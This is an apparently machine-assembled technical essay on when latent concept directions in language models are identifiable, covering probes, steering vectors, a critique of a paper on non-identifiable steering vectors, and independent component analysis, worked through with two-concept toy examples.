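# Structural assumptions that make latent directions identifiable: independence, sparsity, invariance and cross-layer consistency

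## What it means to recover a direction

Much interpretability research on large language models assumes that a model represents a concept, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the space of the model's internal states. Researchers estimate these vectors and use them to detect a concept or to change how the model behaves. However, many different sets of directions usually fit the same internal states and outputs equally well, so any method that returns just one set relies on a further assumption, stated or not.

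Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow it only one value. Researchers have tried to make directions identifiable with four kinds of assumption: that concepts vary independently, that only a few are active at once, that some of their properties stay the same when conditions change, and that one layer's concepts connect to the next layer's in a regular way. Judging whether any of these works requires a clear definition of what counts as recovering a direction.

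### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation and written h. In current models, d is typically in the thousands. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the activation on any input as roughly the sum, over all concepts, of each concept's value times its vector.

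The oldest evidence is word arithmetic. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". More evidence comes from linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, using weights learned from labelled examples. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations while the model runs to shift its behaviour, for instance from false answers towards true ones. They often compute this vector by taking the activations on one text and subtracting those on another that differs only in the concept.

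A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions without labels, usually more than d of them, and rebuilds each activation from only a few. Its users hope that each direction will match one concept a person would recognise. All these tools estimate different things, although people tend to call the output of each one "the direction" for a concept.

### Why the theory starts from h = Az

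Most of the theory begins with the equation h = Az. Here z lists the values of the concepts for one token, and the mixing matrix A has one column per concept. That column is the concept's writing direction: when the concept's value rises by one, the activation moves by exactly that vector. (A constant offset and noise can be added; they change little in what follows.)

This equation is the linear representation hypothesis in matrix form, and statisticians have studied it for decades as factor analysis. Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect it in language models. They suppose that discrete hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token, and show that the last-layer activation of a perfect next-token predictor is then approximately a matrix times a vector of log-probabilities, plus a constant. The vector contains the log-probability of each combination of concept values,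 given the context. The approximation requires a varied enough vocabulary, a context that nearly determines the concepts, and some smoothness in how the concepts relate to individual tokens. So z in this theorem is a set of log-probabilities for the concepts, not the concepts themselves.

They checked one consequence on Llama-2 and Pythia models, using 27 counterfactual pairs that each differ in a binary concept. For each pair they computed the difference between the two activations and trained a linear classifier on the concept. After normalisation, the product of the difference vectors and the classifier weights was close to the identity matrix, as the theorem predicts. This is a weak test because both sets of vectors came from the same pairs, and because unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular anyway, so small off-diagonal entries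 are easy to get.

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend the derivation to a mixture with separate log-probabilities for each concept. They acknowledge that without extra constraints, many different ways of unmixing the activations reproduce them equally well.

### Identifiable up to what?

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) starts from the classical definition, in which a model is identifiable if two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution only when the settings are equal. Neural networks don't meet this definition, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. A workable definition therefore has to specify which differences between parameter settings are allowed.

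Directions usually count as recovered if they match the true ones up to scale and permutation. Doubling a concept's writing direction and halving its values leaves h unchanged, as does flipping both signs or listing the concepts in another order. These changes don't affect interpretation, which is why *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) treats reordering and sign changes as standard allowances in factor analysis.

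Other changes are more serious. For any invertible matrix M, the columns of AM⁻¹ paired with the values Mz give exactly the same activations as A and z, but each new "concept" is generally a blend of the old ones. Requiring the concepts to be uncorrelated and to have unit variance removes some of this freedom. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) uses the same normalisation, which determines the concepts only up to an orthogonal rotation, a rigid turn of the concept axes that may include a reflection. With k concepts, the rotation has k(k − 1)/2 free angles, which is one for two concepts and 4,950 for a hundred.

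### Two concepts in a plane

The smallest case already shows the problem. Let d = 2, and let concept 1 be how French a text is and concept 2 how formal it is. The two are uncorrelated, each has mean zero and unit variance, and their writing directions are

a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8).

The activation's first coordinate is then z1 + 0.6 z2 and its second is 0.8 z2. These coordinates have variances 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 and 0.64, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the covariance matrix of h is [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

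Now turn the concept axes by 45 degrees. The new concept values are (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2, which are again uncorrelated with unit variance. The writing directions that go with them are (a1 + a2)/√2 and (a2 − a1)/√2, or

(1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57).

These columns give the same covariance matrix. The first coordinate has variance 1.28 + 0.08 = 1.36, the second 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, and the covariance is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. An analyst who looks only at variances and covariances (second-order statistics) has no grounds for preferring the pair "French" and "formal" to the pair "French and formal" and "formal but not French". Rotating by any angle other than 45 degrees would also give the same covariance matrix.

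If the concept values follow a Gaussian distribution, more data will not identify the directions, because the mean and covariance describe the distribution completely. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews this old result and how non-Gaussian values can restore identifiability. Factor analysts have often instead used a procedure such as varimax, which picks the rotation with the simplest-looking columns. It always returns a rotation, but whether that rotation is right depends on whether the true columns are simple. The covariance cannot rule out rotated axes, so each of the four assumptions has to do so using a property that the network has.

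### Reading a concept and writing it

Suppose someone has settled the rotation and knows a1 and a2. To recover the value of concept 1 from an activation h, they need its reading direction, the vector whose dot product with h equals z1. Its dot product must be 1 with a1 and 0 with a2. The only vector that meets both conditions is (1, −0.75), whose dot product with a2 is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

This vector is about 37 degrees from a1, and using either in place of the other causes errors. Reading with a1 returns z1 + 0.6 z2, which mixes in formality and correlates with concept 1 at only 0.86. Steering with the reading direction is worse, because adding (1, −0.75) to an activation raises concept 1 by 1.56 and lowers concept 2 by 0.94. A researcher who steers with perfect probe weights therefore makes the text more French but also considerably less formal.

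Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the writing direction a pattern and the reading direction a filter. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records the heartbeat alone. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, with weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude although the second sensor contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

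Haufe and colleagues also proved that the pattern equals the covariance matrix of the data times the filter, divided by the variance of the signal the filter extracts. In the two-concept example, the signal has variance 1, and the covariance matrix times (1, −0.75) is (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is a1. But the formula does not correct the rotation. It also converts the reading direction for the first turned concept, (0.71, 0.35), into a pattern, (1.13, 0.57). Haufe and colleagues note more generally that the pattern is only as correct as the decomposition that produced the filter.

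The same gap appears inside artificial networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) altered images in controlled ways, for example by stamping a date and time on photographs of skin lesions, so they could measure the true direction of the added concept. In their VGG16 networks, the weights of a linear classifier separated images with the concept from those without it better than the difference between the two groups' average activations did. But that difference lay closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer and on all three controlled datasets. The classifier weights also shifted with the random seed and the regularisation strength, particularly when data were scarce.

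Averages give the right direction only if the other concepts balance out across the two groups. If French texts in the sample tended to be formal, with a correlation of 0.5 between French and formality, the covariance of the activation with concept 1 would point along a1 + 0.5 a2 = (1.3, 0.4) instead of a1.

### What training pins down

The discussion so far took one network's activations as given. Training does not fully determine the activations either, and Roeder and colleagues worked out how much they can vary for a broad family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. The output layer of these models has a vector g(y) for each token y. It scores each token by the dot product of g(y) with the last-layer activation, then converts the scores into probabilities.

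If two models with the same d assign the same probabilities in every context, they must also agree on the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. This ratio depends only on the dot product of h with the difference between the two token vectors, so the dot product must be the same in both models. The diversity condition requires d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. These pairs give d linear equations in d unknowns, and solving them yields h′ = Mh, where the invertible matrix M is the same for every context.

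The theorem implies that if a linear probe can read a concept in one of the models, some linear probe can read it in the other. But a model's behaviour does not determine the cosine similarity between two concept vectors. The second model's writing directions are Ma1 and Ma2, and M can be any invertible matrix as long as the token vectors change to compensate. In the two-concept example, the angle between a1 and a2 is 53 degrees. Choosing M = A⁻¹ maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, without changing any output probability.

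Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal d. The linear map then relates only the subspace of the activations that affects the output probabilities. Outside that subspace, activations can differ arbitrarily between the models, even nonlinearly. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) similarly describes how the activations of a perfect next-token predictor can still drift along directions that the output layer ignores. Marconato and colleagues proved that, within the subspace that affects the output, several linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. One such property is whether a probe can read the answer to a query.

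Trained models meet these conditions only roughly. Marconato and colleagues point out that a fixed d limits which distributions a model can express, and that a softmax output gives every string some probability, even strings that never occur in real text. The empirical support is also partial. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four public sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well a linear map could align each pair of models. The last layers aligned much better than three earlier layers. The theorem predicts this pattern because it covers only the last layer, but researchers often probe and steer at middle layers, where it gives no guarantee.

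### Three targets that can come apart

"Recovering the direction" of a concept can mean finding the vector that generated the data, the vector that a method returns on every run, or the vector that the model uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish such claims on a six-level scale. Three of the levels are decoding a concept's value, recovering its direction up to permutation, sign and scale, and changing behaviour by intervening on it. Evidence for one level is not automatically evidence for the others, as the two-concept example shows.

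Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising a covariance matrix, finds the perpendicular axes of greatest and least variance. Here those axes lie along (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are the columns of the 45-degree turn. With enough data, every run will return these same axes, which blend French and formal. Agreement between runs shows that a method's answer is stable, but a method that relies on a wrong assumption can also give a stable answer.

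A direction can help generate the data without the model using it. Suppose the later layers depend only on the second coordinate of h, which is 0.8 z2, so concept 1 has no influence on the output. The vector a1 still helped generate the data, and a probe along (1, −0.75) still reads concept 1 without error, but adding a1 to the activation does not change the output. Adding the blend (1.13, 0.57) does, so the blend would pass a steering test.

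The generating direction is also the hardest of the three to determine in practice. In a simulation, we know it because someone wrote A into the code. In a trained language model, the equation that multiplies z by A is a hypothesis about the activations training produced, and it may hold for some concepts and fail for others. We can measure behaviour instead, but in this toy network any two vectors with the same second entry have identical effects on the output, so we cannot distinguish them by steering.

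## The argument that steering vectors cannot be recovered from behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that real language models have the same problem as the toy network, on a much larger scale. They claim that for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions change the output in the same way. If they are right, a vector that reliably makes text more formal may still not be the direction along which the model represents formality.

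The paper's conclusions differ between versions. Version 1 also proposed four assumptions that would make the vector recoverable. The current version, version 4, keeps the negative result, drops this proposal and reports new experiments.

### Why a null space hides part of a vector

Steering adds αv to the activation at one layer, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The remaining layers turn the activation into logits, the scores from which the model computes token probabilities. When α is small, the logits change by approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation.

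Let v0 be a nonzero vector with Jv0 = 0. Then

J(v + v0) = Jv + Jv0 = Jv,

so v and v + v0 have the same effect on the logits, to first order. The vectors with this property make up the null space of J. Every multiple of v0 belongs to it too, so one such vector is enough to produce infinitely many equivalents of v. This is Proposition 1 in Venkatesh and Kurapath. The null space has d − r dimensions, where r is the rank of J, the number of independent directions in which the output responds.

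With a single output, the toy network's J is a multiple of (0, 1), so its null space is the horizontal axis. Steering with the writing direction for formality, a2 = (0.6, 0.8), therefore has exactly the same effect on the output as steering with (0, 0.8) or (−3, 0.8).

The proposition requires J to have a nonzero vector in its null space, and the shape of J doesn't guarantee one. J has a row for every token and a column for every entry of the activation. Vocabularies are much larger than d, so J can have rank d, in which case only the zero vector has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this and rely on the effective rank, which is the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest one, such as one ten-thousandth. Singular values are the factors by which J stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. But a direction with a small nonzero singular value still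 has a weak effect, which a stronger push or a more precise measurement could reveal. A low effective rank therefore gives only approximate equivalence, and only for moderate lengths of v0.

Strong steering along an exact null vector can also change the output. If the output were h2 + h1², its derivative along the first coordinate would be zero at h1 = 0, yet adding (3, 0) would raise the output by 9. The paper leaves the nonlinear case to future work, although its definition of equivalence requires identical outputs at every prompt and every strength.

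Venkatesh and Kurapath assume in their theorem that a researcher can see the activations at one layer, but their definition of equivalence compares only outputs. Steering vectors, however, are usually computed from activations. They compute theirs as the average activation on 50 prompts that ask for a trait minus the average on 50 that ask for its opposite. This calculation has one answer even when there is a null space, but the null space limits what anyone can learn about that answer by steering with it.

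### A null space that changes with the prompt

The Jacobian depends on the activation at which it is evaluated, so it should be written J(x), where x is the prompt. A vector can go undetected on every prompt only if it lies in the null space of every J(x), and the intersection of many null spaces may contain only the zero vector.

Suppose the toy network has J = (0, 1) on the first prompt and J = (1, 1) on a second. The null space is the horizontal axis for the first prompt and the line through zero and (1, −1) for the second, so the two meet only at zero. The two prompts together therefore determine the vector, although either one alone leaves a line of possible vectors. Steering with a2 changes the output by 0.8 on the first prompt and by 1.4 on the second, and the equations v2 = 0.8 and v1 + v2 = 1.4 have only one solution, (0.6, 0.8).

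Transformers contain at least one null direction that behaves like this. Llama and Qwen models divide the final activation by its root-mean-square size before computing logits. Lengthening that activation has almost no effect on the output, so the last-layer activation is a null direction. This direction changes with the context, so intersecting the null spaces of two prompts removes it.

How quickly the intersection shrinks depends on how much the prompts' sensitive directions overlap. Venkatesh and Kurapath report an effective rank of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, where d is 2,048. If each prompt's sensitive directions were unrelated to the others', each new prompt would remove another 57 or 139 dimensions from the intersection, and nothing would remain after 72 prompts on Llama or 15 on Qwen. If all prompts shared the same sensitive directions, adding prompts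 after the first would not shrink the intersection any further.

The paper assumes this second situation. Its diagram shows every prompt on Qwen measuring the same 139 dimensions, and the paper argues that the model's weights, rather than the prompts, determine the null space. But the slope of the function that the later layers compute varies from one activation to another, even though the weights fix the function itself.

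The paper also makes the argument statistically. If a researcher observes Jv plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher information, which limits how precisely an unbiased method can estimate v, is JᵀJ/σ². It is zero along every null direction, so repeating measurements on one prompt cannot help. But the information matrices from different prompts add up. In the toy case, JᵀJ is [[0, 0], [0, 1]] for the first prompt and [[1, 1], [1, 1]] for the second. Neither matrix has an inverse, but their sum, [[1, 1], [1, 2]], does. A researcher could test a real model the same way by stacking the Jacobians from many varied prompts and computing the rank of the result. The paper defines this stacked matrix in an appendix but estimates the rank in another way.

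Some overlap between prompts is likely, since the same later layers process all of them. Some directions at a middle layer may well have very little influence on any ordinary prompt. But Proposition 1 does not establish this, and someone would have to measure it in each network.

### Adding a random perpendicular vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath ran their experiments on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layers 12 and 16. For each trait they wrote contrasting prompts, such as requests for a professional email about the quarter's performance and for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. After extracting v, they drew a random vector and removed its component along v, leaving a perpendicular vector w. They then generated text with v and with v + w and scored both sets for the trait. In an earlier version, the scorer was a formula that combined counts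 of formal and informal markers, or their equivalents for other traits, with features such as sentence length to give a value between 0 and 1.

They compared the two sets of scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. In the paper's current version, the mean d was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. With 100 prompts in each group, two identical interventions would give an average of about 0.11 by chance, so this test found essentially no difference between v and v + w.

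One would expect this even if J had no null space. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the direction that most affects formality, so adding it should leave formality roughly unchanged while changing other things that the scorer does not measure.

The length of w also matters. In the current version's behavioural tests, w has length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding w would turn it by less than six degrees. The earlier version's procedure scales w so that v + w is about as long as v. By Pythagoras, the squared length of v + w is the sum of the squared lengths of v and w, so this instruction, read literally, makes w very short.

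Venkatesh and Kurapath checked whether the equivalence holds more widely by repeating the test in four environments: standard prompts, new topics such as medicine and law, new genres such as tweets and academic writing, and prompts about refusals and ethical dilemmas. In the earlier version, Cohen's d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 across 24 combinations of model, trait and environment, with a mean of 0.35. In the current version, it is close to 0.7 for two traits in one environment. They interpret the earlier results as showing that the equivalence persists when the prompts change, but 0.7 is well above their own threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

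Some of this could be noise, because small samples inflate Cohen's d. With only ten prompts per group, chance alone would produce a mean of about 0.37. If the larger differences are real, they count against the paper's interpretation, since they would mean that v and v + w can be told apart using prompts from some environments.

The current version also compares vectors from two extraction methods. Their cosine similarities range from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means identical directions and two random vectors would typically fall within about 0.02 of zero. The methods clearly produce different directions, but the difference need not come from a null space. Different methods can estimate different quantities, as with the writing and reading directions of a concept discussed earlier. The comparison would demonstrate non-identifiability in the sense of Proposition 1 only if both vectors changed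 the output in the same way, which a low cosine similarity does not establish.

### The perpendicular vector on its own

More surprisingly, when the authors steered with w alone in version 1, the text scored between 96% and 101% of what it scored with v. They concluded that the perpendicular vector steers as well as the extracted one. The abstract on the ICLR conference website, under the title *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, likewise reports that perpendicular perturbations achieve 95 to 100% of the original efficacy.

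Proposition 1 predicts the opposite. If w belongs to the null space, steering with w alone should do nothing.

The percentage may simply reflect a missing baseline. Suppose unsteered text averages 0.86 for formality and v raises the average to 0.88. A vector with no effect would leave the score at 0.86, which is 98% of 0.88. Subtracting the unsteered score first would give v an effect of 0.02 and the other vector an effect of 0, so the ratio would be 0%.

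Two details suggest that Venkatesh and Kurapath divided raw scores. First, they attribute values above 100% to scores close to the top of the scale. Second, they tested formality at four steering strengths and reported that v and v + w differed by at most 0.022 on Qwen, a deviation of less than 2.5%. For 0.022 to be under 2.5% of a score, the score must be above 0.88. When scores are this close to the maximum, almost any vector that leaves the text fluent would reach nearly 100%.

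If they did subtract the baseline, their results are hard to reconcile. To first order, the effect of v + w is the effect of v plus the effect of w. In the main test, v + w had the same effect as v, so the effect of w must be near zero. If w alone also has the same effect as v, the effect of v must be near zero too. A scorer stuck at its upper limit could produce both results, but it could not show that two vectors are equivalent.

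### Measuring the logits directly

Comparing logits avoids the scorer's problems. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the distance between the logits under v and those under v + w, this time with w as long as v. They divided this distance by the distance between the logits under v and those under an unrelated random vector of the same length. In the current version of the paper, the ratio is between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 for Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath take ratios below 1 as evidence that perpendicular changes preserve the output better than random ones do.

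However, geometry alone puts the ratio below 1. Call the common length L. The vectors v and v + w are a distance L apart. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so its distance from v is √(L² + L²), or about 1.41L. If the logits responded equally to movement in every direction, with no null space, the ratio would be 1/1.41, or 0.71, which is almost exactly where Qwen's ratios lie.

Llama's lower ratios do need another explanation, and the reported distances suggest one. The squared distance in the denominator is close to the sum of the squared shifts that v and w cause, so the two shifts are roughly perpendicular in logit space. A ratio of 0.47 then implies that v moves the logits about 1.9 times as far as w does, although the two vectors are equally long. So in Llama the extracted vector has an unusually strong effect for its length. This is mild evidence that the extraction found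 something the network responds to, but it is little evidence of how many directions the network ignores.

The distances are also a problem for the null-space interpretation. For formality on Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by 43.7, and adding w moved them by a further 40.9, whereas adding a null vector would not have moved them at all. If only 139 of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions affected the output, about 7% of w's squared length would fall in them, and w would move the logits roughly a quarter as far as an equally long vector lying entirely within them. Since w moved the logits almost as far as v did, either v must also lie mostly outside those 139 dimensions or the output must respond to many more than 139.

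Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a reply that holds even if w has detectable effects. They compare the effect of v to a steady wind and the effect of w to turbulence, which may carry as much energy but pushes the text in no consistent direction. This is a reasonable explanation for the unchanged trait scores, but in giving it they concede that anyone who looks at the logits can tell the two vectors apart.

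The estimate of 139 is itself doubtful, as is the estimate of 57 for Llama. Both come from a covariance matrix computed over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. A covariance matrix from 200 samples has rank at most 199, so the estimates would have been far below 2,048 or 4,096 for any network.

A direction with low variance can also still influence the output. If every text in a sample were equally formal, the activations would not vary with formality, but adding a2 could still change the output. The paper reports that the null space makes up 86 to 94% of the activation space, figures that match one minus the rank divided by 1,000. Using d instead of 1,000 would give 93% for Qwen and 99% for Llama.

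### How little a trait score determines

The experiments do not show that language models have many directions that no prompt can detect. But the algebra of Proposition 1 is correct, and a closely related argument applies to the usual way of evaluating steering, whether or not J has a null space.

Researchers typically report one number, such as the average formality of the steered texts. To first order, the change in that number is the dot product of v with a single vector, the average gradient of the score. All vectors with the same dot product produce the same first-order change, and they fill a space of d − 1 dimensions. Using more prompts makes the average more precise but does not add a second number.

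For example, the Jacobians of the two toy prompts, (0, 1) and (1, 1), average to (0.5, 1), so steering with a2 = (0.6, 0.8) raises the output by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 on average. Steering with (2.2, 0), a multiple of the French direction a1, also raises it by 1.1 on average. Someone who looked only at the average would find "French" and "formal" equally good formality vectors. Someone who looked at each prompt separately could distinguish them, because a2 raises the output by 0.8 and 1.4, while (2.2, 0) raises it by 0 and 2.2.

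Other work on steering also finds behaviour insensitive to geometry. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) extracted vectors for sets of personality traits in three model families, then made them perpendicular using Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones. The models' behaviour hardly changed. This is unsurprising for traits from two established personality inventories, whose vectors were already almost perpendicular, but it is informative for an ad hoc list of traits, whose vectors overlapped substantially. Trait scores can also hide inconsistency. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that vectors from seven prompt types all had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples.

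A successful steering test shows that a vector influences the trait, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the trait along that vector, because many other vectors would also have passed.

### Four proposed remedies

Proposition 2 in version 1 of Venkatesh and Kurapath listed four assumptions under which the steering vector was supposed to become identifiable.

One such assumption is statistical independence. If concepts z1 and z2 are independent, a blend such as z1 + cz2 is not independent of z2 unless c is zero, so requiring independence rules out the blend. The paper cites a theorem that only reordering and rescaling preserve independence, but omits the condition that at most one concept be Gaussian. Without that condition the claim is false, because rotating two independent Gaussian concepts of equal variance by 45 degrees also preserves independence.

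Another proposed assumption is sparsity: among vectors that fit the observed behaviour equally well, choose the one with the fewest nonzero entries. In the toy network with J = (0, 1), every vector of the form (t, 0.8) acts like a2, and the sparsest is (0, 0.8). This answer is unique but wrong, because a2 is (0.6, 0.8). Sparsity helps only if the true vector is sparse in the coordinates the researcher uses.

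The paper also proposes comparing vectors extracted in different environments. Formality might go with jargon in academic prose, a professional tone in business and precise wording in law, so a vector extracted in one of these settings would combine formality with the concept correlated with it there. Keeping only the part common to all three vectors would remove these correlated concepts, but it would not remove a null-space component that appeared in all three.

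Venkatesh and Kurapath's remaining proposal was consistency between layers. Suppose a matrix W maps small changes at layer 8 to the changes they cause at layer 12. W should then map a genuine steering vector at layer 8 to the vector extracted at layer 12. They argued that a null-space component at layer 8 would generally leave the null space by layer 12 and become observable there.

This is impossible by the chain rule if W is the network's own first-order map. Layer 8 affects the output through layer 12, so J8 = J12W. If J8v0 = 0, then J12(Wv0) = 0, so the mapped component lies in the null space of J12. It may still cause a mismatch between Wv8 and the vector extracted at layer 12, but a researcher would have to compare activations to find it, because the output would look the same.

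All four proposals therefore depend on something other than steering results, whether the distribution of the concepts, the form of the vector or the activations in several settings or layers. Version 4 omits Proposition 2. It instead acknowledges that the paper does not test whether independence constraints, sparsity or invariance can recover an identifiable representation, and leaves that to future work. The ICLR abstract still lists all four proposals as conditions under which identifiability returns.

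## The case for independent components

Two concepts are statistically independent when the value of one gives no information about the other. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and it usually rules out every rotation that would blend the concepts. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard method for exploiting independence. In the textbook example, two loudspeakers play different pieces of music, two microphones each record a mixture, and ICA recovers the separate pieces. In a language model, the concepts correspond to the loudspeakers and the entries of the activation correspond to the microphones.

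### Why independence fixes the rotation

Pierre Comon proved the central theorem in 1994. It assumes that h = Az, that A is square and invertible, and that the concepts are mutually independent with at most one of them Gaussian. Under these conditions, the distribution of h determines A up to scale and permutation. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof and shows that only one of two competing solutions has to meet the Gaussian condition. So if an analyst finds independent components of which at most one is Gaussian, any other solution with independent components differs only in order and scale.

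The reason is an older result about sums, which *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) also uses. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian. Rotating French and formal by 45 degrees gives (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2. Both sums contain both concepts, so they can be independent only if both concepts are Gaussian.

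For any other distribution, the turned values are uncorrelated but still dependent. Suppose both concepts follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With unit variance, the average of z⁴ is 6. If the turned values were independent, the average product of their squares would be 1, but it is (6 + 6 − 2)/4 = 2.5. A text with an extreme value for French has large turned values on both axes, so the two tend to be large together. ICA uses this dependence, which the covariance matrix does not capture.

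### Whitening and the search for non-Gaussian axes

Most ICA algorithms work in two steps. The first, whitening, transforms the activation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. One way to do this is to measure the activation along its principal axes and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the two-concept example, these axes are (2, 1) and (−1, 2), with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, so the whitened coordinates are (2h1 + h2)/√8 and (2h2 − h1)/√2. Substituting h1 = z1 + 0.6 z2 and h2 = 0.8 z2 gives

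(z1 + z2)/√2 and (z2 − z1)/√2.

Whitening has therefore removed the unequal lengths and the slant of the writing directions, and only a rotation of 45 degrees remains.

The second step searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The idea comes from the central limit theorem, according to which sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. A common measure is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, 3 for a Laplace distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. If w is a vector of length 1, the excess kurtosis of w1z1 + w2z2 is w1⁴ times that of z1 plus w2⁴ times that of z2. For two Laplace concepts, an axis at angle t from concept 1 therefore has excess kurtosis

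3(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

| Angle from concept 1 | Both Laplace | Concept 1 Laplace, concept 2 Gaussian | Both Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.88 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 90° | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When both concepts are Laplace, the peaks lie exactly at the two true axes. When concept 1 is Laplace and concept 2 is Gaussian, the curve still peaks at concept 1's axis, and the other axis must be perpendicular to it in the whitened space. This is why the theorem allows one Gaussian concept. When both are Gaussian, the curve is flat and the search can't recover either axis.

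Converting the Laplace solution back to the original coordinates gives the reading directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Inverting the matrix with these rows gives the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) as columns, so the method has recovered the concepts without labels.

A search based on kurtosis can fail even when the theorem holds. In Forré's example, a variable equals a or −a with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise 0. Its excess kurtosis is 0, although it is far from Gaussian. Excess kurtosis rises quickly as the nonzero values become rarer, reaching 97 when they occur on 1% of tokens. ICA is therefore very sensitive to rarely active concepts in language models.

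### More concepts than dimensions, and noise

Comon's theorem allows at most d concepts, but a language model may represent many more. If there are more than d concepts and none is Gaussian, the columns of A are identifiable exactly when no two of them lie along the same line, according to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

Knowing the directions is not always enough to recover the concept values. Suppose the toy network also represents how technical a text is, with writing direction (0, 1). The activation (1.6, 0.8) could then come from a text with values of 1 for French and 1 for formal, or from one with 1.6 for French and 0.8 for technical. The activation gives only two equations for the three unknown values, so choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption, such as sparsity. Standard ICA algorithms avoid the problem by returning no more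 than d components.

Forré proves that the columns remain identifiable when Gaussian noise of any covariance is added to the activation, as long as every concept is non-Gaussian. The concept distributions may still be ambiguous, because a Gaussian component of a concept could equally well belong to the noise. Laplace concepts have no Gaussian component, so restricting the solution to concepts without one removes this ambiguity. The value of a concept on a particular token remains uncertain because the noise on that token is unknown.

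The two-step algorithm is more fragile than the theorem, because whitening treats noise as if it came from the concepts. If each coordinate in the toy network has independent noise with variance 0.2, the columns for French and formal are 82 degrees apart after whitening instead of 90. The search considers only perpendicular axes, so it cannot match both columns.

### Nonlinear mixing

If the activation can be any invertible function of the concepts, independence no longer identifies them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that any data with a positive density can be written as a function of independent variables in infinitely many ways.

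The construction Forré describes is easy to carry out in the toy network. It replaces h1 with its percentile among all texts, and h2 with its percentile among texts that have the same h1. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the first is, so the two are independent, and together they determine h. But h1 is z1 + 0.6 z2, so the first percentile ranks texts by a blend of French and formality. Locatello and colleagues proved a related impossibility result in 2019 for neural networks trained to separate the factors behind unlabelled data.

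The linear representation hypothesis excludes such functions by assumption. When it fails, researchers have restored identifiability with an auxiliary variable, which is extra information observed with each data point. For an activation, this variable might be the language of the text or the dataset the text came from. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) assumes that the concepts are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and that their distributions change with it. If the distributions change in sufficiently varied ways, the concepts are identifiable up to permutation and a separate, possibly nonlinear transformation of each one.

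In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) pair each data point with an auxiliary variable, create false pairs by randomising that variable, and train a classifier to tell the true pairs from the false ones. To succeed, the classifier must learn how the data's distribution depends on the auxiliary variable.

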